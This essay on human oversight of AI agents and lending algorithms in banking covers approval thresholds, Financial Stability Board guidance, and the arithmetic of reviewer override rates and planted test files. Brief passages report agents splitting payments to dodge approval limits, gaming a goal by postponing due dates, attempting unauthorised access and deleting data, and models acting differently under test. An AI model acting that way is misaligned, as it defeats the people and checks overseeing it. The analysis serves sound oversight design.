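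A trigger for human approval works only if it is well defined. Suppose a bank requires approval for payments above €10,000. An agent that has to pay a supplier €90,000 could make ten payments of €9,000 without requesting approval, even if it isn't trying to evade the rule. The bank would also need a limit on the total paid to one recipient in a day. If it sets the limits too low, staff will see so many requests that they stop reading them, as the traders at Citigroup seem to have done with warnings.

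The Board also dropped its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt human resources controls to them. It now tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. This is a sensible change. An employee told to reduce the number of overdue loans knows that the bank wants its money back and starts phoning borrowers, whereas an agent might reduce the number to zero by postponing every due date. Firms can still use the helpful parts of the comparison without calling agents employees. In June the Board separately recommended giving each agent its own identifier and limiting which systems it can reach.

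Those limits matter because agents do not always stay within their task. DIGIT describes a case study in the final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems without permission, and that one tried to delete data files.

Approval triggers are based on the assumption that people will not approve every action. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, made that assumption explicit in *Agents of change* (2026). She told a central bankers' conference in June that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated accountability frameworks might be needed. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, called this a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

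Breeden and the Board do not really disagree, since a bank that asks for approval only of large or unusual payments has already given up approving every action. But Breeden raised a problem that no single bank's triggers can solve. If many firms' trading agents respond in the same way to the same news, each may stay within its limits while together they push prices down. The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulated markets to find out which features of agents make them move as a herd. Breeden suggested that regulators might need safeguards that could limit or stop trading across a whole market, like the pause that ended the fall in E-mini prices in 2010. Breeden also warned those who rely on testing before launch that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.

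### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Ben Green, who ran the Lending Club experiment with Chen, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on condition that people oversee them.
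2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them.
3. The condition therefore reassures the public without making the algorithms safe.
4. Agencies and suppliers can then adopt faulty systems and leave the overseer to answer for the results.

Green recommends that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The plan would then need public review and approval.

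The argument concerns governments, but it also applies to a bank that buys a credit model it can't explain and adds a reviewer to satisfy its auditors. Adding the reviewer may keep people from asking whether the bank should use the model.

Johann Laux accepts much of the evidence in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) but draws a different conclusion. Democracies do not trust officials to be competent and honest, so they limit officials' terms, make them give reasons and let courts review their actions. Laux wants the rules for overseers to anticipate their failings in the same way. The second step is also arguably too sweeping. Lu's loan evaluators improved on an accurate algorithm when they had enough information and could see its reasons, so people can oversee algorithms effectively under some conditions.

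Both replies support a rule that requires evidence about what the human achieves, which is close to what Green asked for, but neither justifies a rule that only requires a human to be involved. The remaining disagreement is largely about timing. Green wants the evidence before anyone uses the system, whereas the Financial Stability Board mostly relies on firms to assess their overseers while the system is in use. A bank can gather better evidence from real cases, but by then mistakes will already have harmed some applicants.

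### What an override rate can hide

An invented bank shows how an auditor might gather such evidence. Its software refuses 1,200 loan applications a day, of which 60 are wrong because the applicant would have repaid. Four reviewers check every refusal. Each has seven working hours, so together they have 28 hours, or 1,680 minutes:

1,680 / 1,200 = 1.4 minutes per case

Time per case is the easiest thing to measure, and auditors can use it to identify cases where a proper check was impossible. A reviewer can't phone an applicant or read three months of bank statements in 1.4 minutes. But a longer time doesn't prove that a check took place, because the reviewer may leave a file open for ten minutes while doing something else. Auditors would learn more from a log of which documents the reviewer opened.

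Suppose the reviewers catch 30% of the wrong refusals and mistakenly reverse 2% of the 1,140 correct ones:

good overrides = 60 × 0.30 = 18

bad overrides = 1,140 × 0.02 ≈ 23

override rate = (18 + 23) / 1,200 ≈ 3.4%

The reviewers corrected 18 mistakes and made 23 new ones, leaving the bank with 65 wrong decisions instead of the 60 the software would have made alone. Their override rate of 3.4% looks healthy because they are evidently not approving everything, but it doesn't measure whether their changes improve the decisions. The review might still be worthwhile if a wrong refusal does more harm than a bad loan, though on these figures it would have to do about 1.3 times as much harm, before counting the reviewers' wages.

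The same override rate could also come from teams with very different judgement. Reviewers who picked 41 files at random would make about 2 good overrides and 39 bad ones, while reviewers with perfect judgement but limited time might make 41 good ones.

Patterns in the overrides are more informative than the overall rate. The Financial Stability Board wants firms to investigate when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, which may mean they are rubber-stamping, and when they override so often that the agent seems to be pursuing the wrong aims. A bank could also assign files to reviewers at random. If one reviewer then reverses 1 refusal in 300 and another reverses 27 in 300, at least one of them is probably making many mistakes. If overrides become less frequent in the last hour of each shift, that would suggest fatigue, but none of these patterns shows which decisions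 were right.

### Planted files and successful appeals

A bank can test whether its reviewers catch wrong refusals by planting errors, as researchers do in laboratories. It could take old applications from borrowers who repaid in full, change the names, and put them in the queue marked as refused. The auditor knows that each refusal is wrong and can count how many the reviewers reverse. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures. A grid company can't safely plant a fault on a live power line, but it can hide one in a simulator exercise.

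Small tests give imprecise estimates. If reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 30%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%. If they catch 150 of 500, the interval narrows to about 26% to 34%, but planting 500 files at ten a day would take 50 working days. The bank should also plant correct refusals, using borrowers who defaulted, because otherwise reviewers who reversed every refusal would get a perfect score.

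The planted files may also be easier to catch than the software's real mistakes. The borrowers who repaid were people the bank had once approved, so their applications may look stronger than those the software wrongly refuses today. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted files, too. It is fair to tell reviewers that the tests exist, but not which files are planted.

Successful appeals avoid this problem because they concern real applicants. Each one identifies a case that both the software and the reviewer got wrong, and the bank can check how long the reviewer spent on it and what they read. But as with the blocked couriers, they give only a minimum count of errors.

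### Two hundred files at 8.4 minutes each

The bank could use the same four reviewers differently. If they checked only the 200 refusals about which the software was least certain, they would have 8.4 minutes for each. Whether this is better depends on three assumptions:

- The 200 files contain 36 of the 60 wrong refusals.
- With more time, reviewers catch 70% of the wrong refusals they see.
- They mistakenly reverse 5% of the correct ones, a higher share than before because borderline cases are harder.

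They would then make about 25 good overrides and 8 bad ones.

| Arrangement | Wrong refusals left | Bad loans added by reviewers | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| All 1,200 refusals, 1.4 minutes each | 42 | 23 | 65 |
| The 200 least certain, 8.4 minutes each | 35 | 8 | 43 |

The override rate across all refusals would fall from 3.4% to 2.8%, even though oversight had improved. A supervisor who set a minimum override rate could therefore push the bank towards the worse arrangement.

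The result depends mostly on the assumption about the 36 errors. If the software's uncertainty were unrelated to its mistakes, the 200 files would contain only 10 wrong refusals, and the reviewers would catch 7. For the reviewers to catch 18, as they did when they checked everything, the 200 files must contain at least 26. The EDPS recommends that systems provide confidence scores, but these help only if they are lower when the software is wrong. A program that ignores severance payments may give a very high score when it wrongly refuses someone who has just received one.

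Under selective review, 1,000 refusals a day go out with no human involvement. In the EU, the bank would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR to issue them.

The bank can guard against mistakes the system makes with confidence by having reviewers check some confident refusals in place of a few uncertain files. If they checked 180 uncertain files a day and 20 of the more confident refusals, chosen at random, they would see 400 of these refusals in a month of 20 working days. On the assumptions above, about ten of the 400 would be wrong, which might be enough for someone to notice that several of the applicants had just received severance pay.
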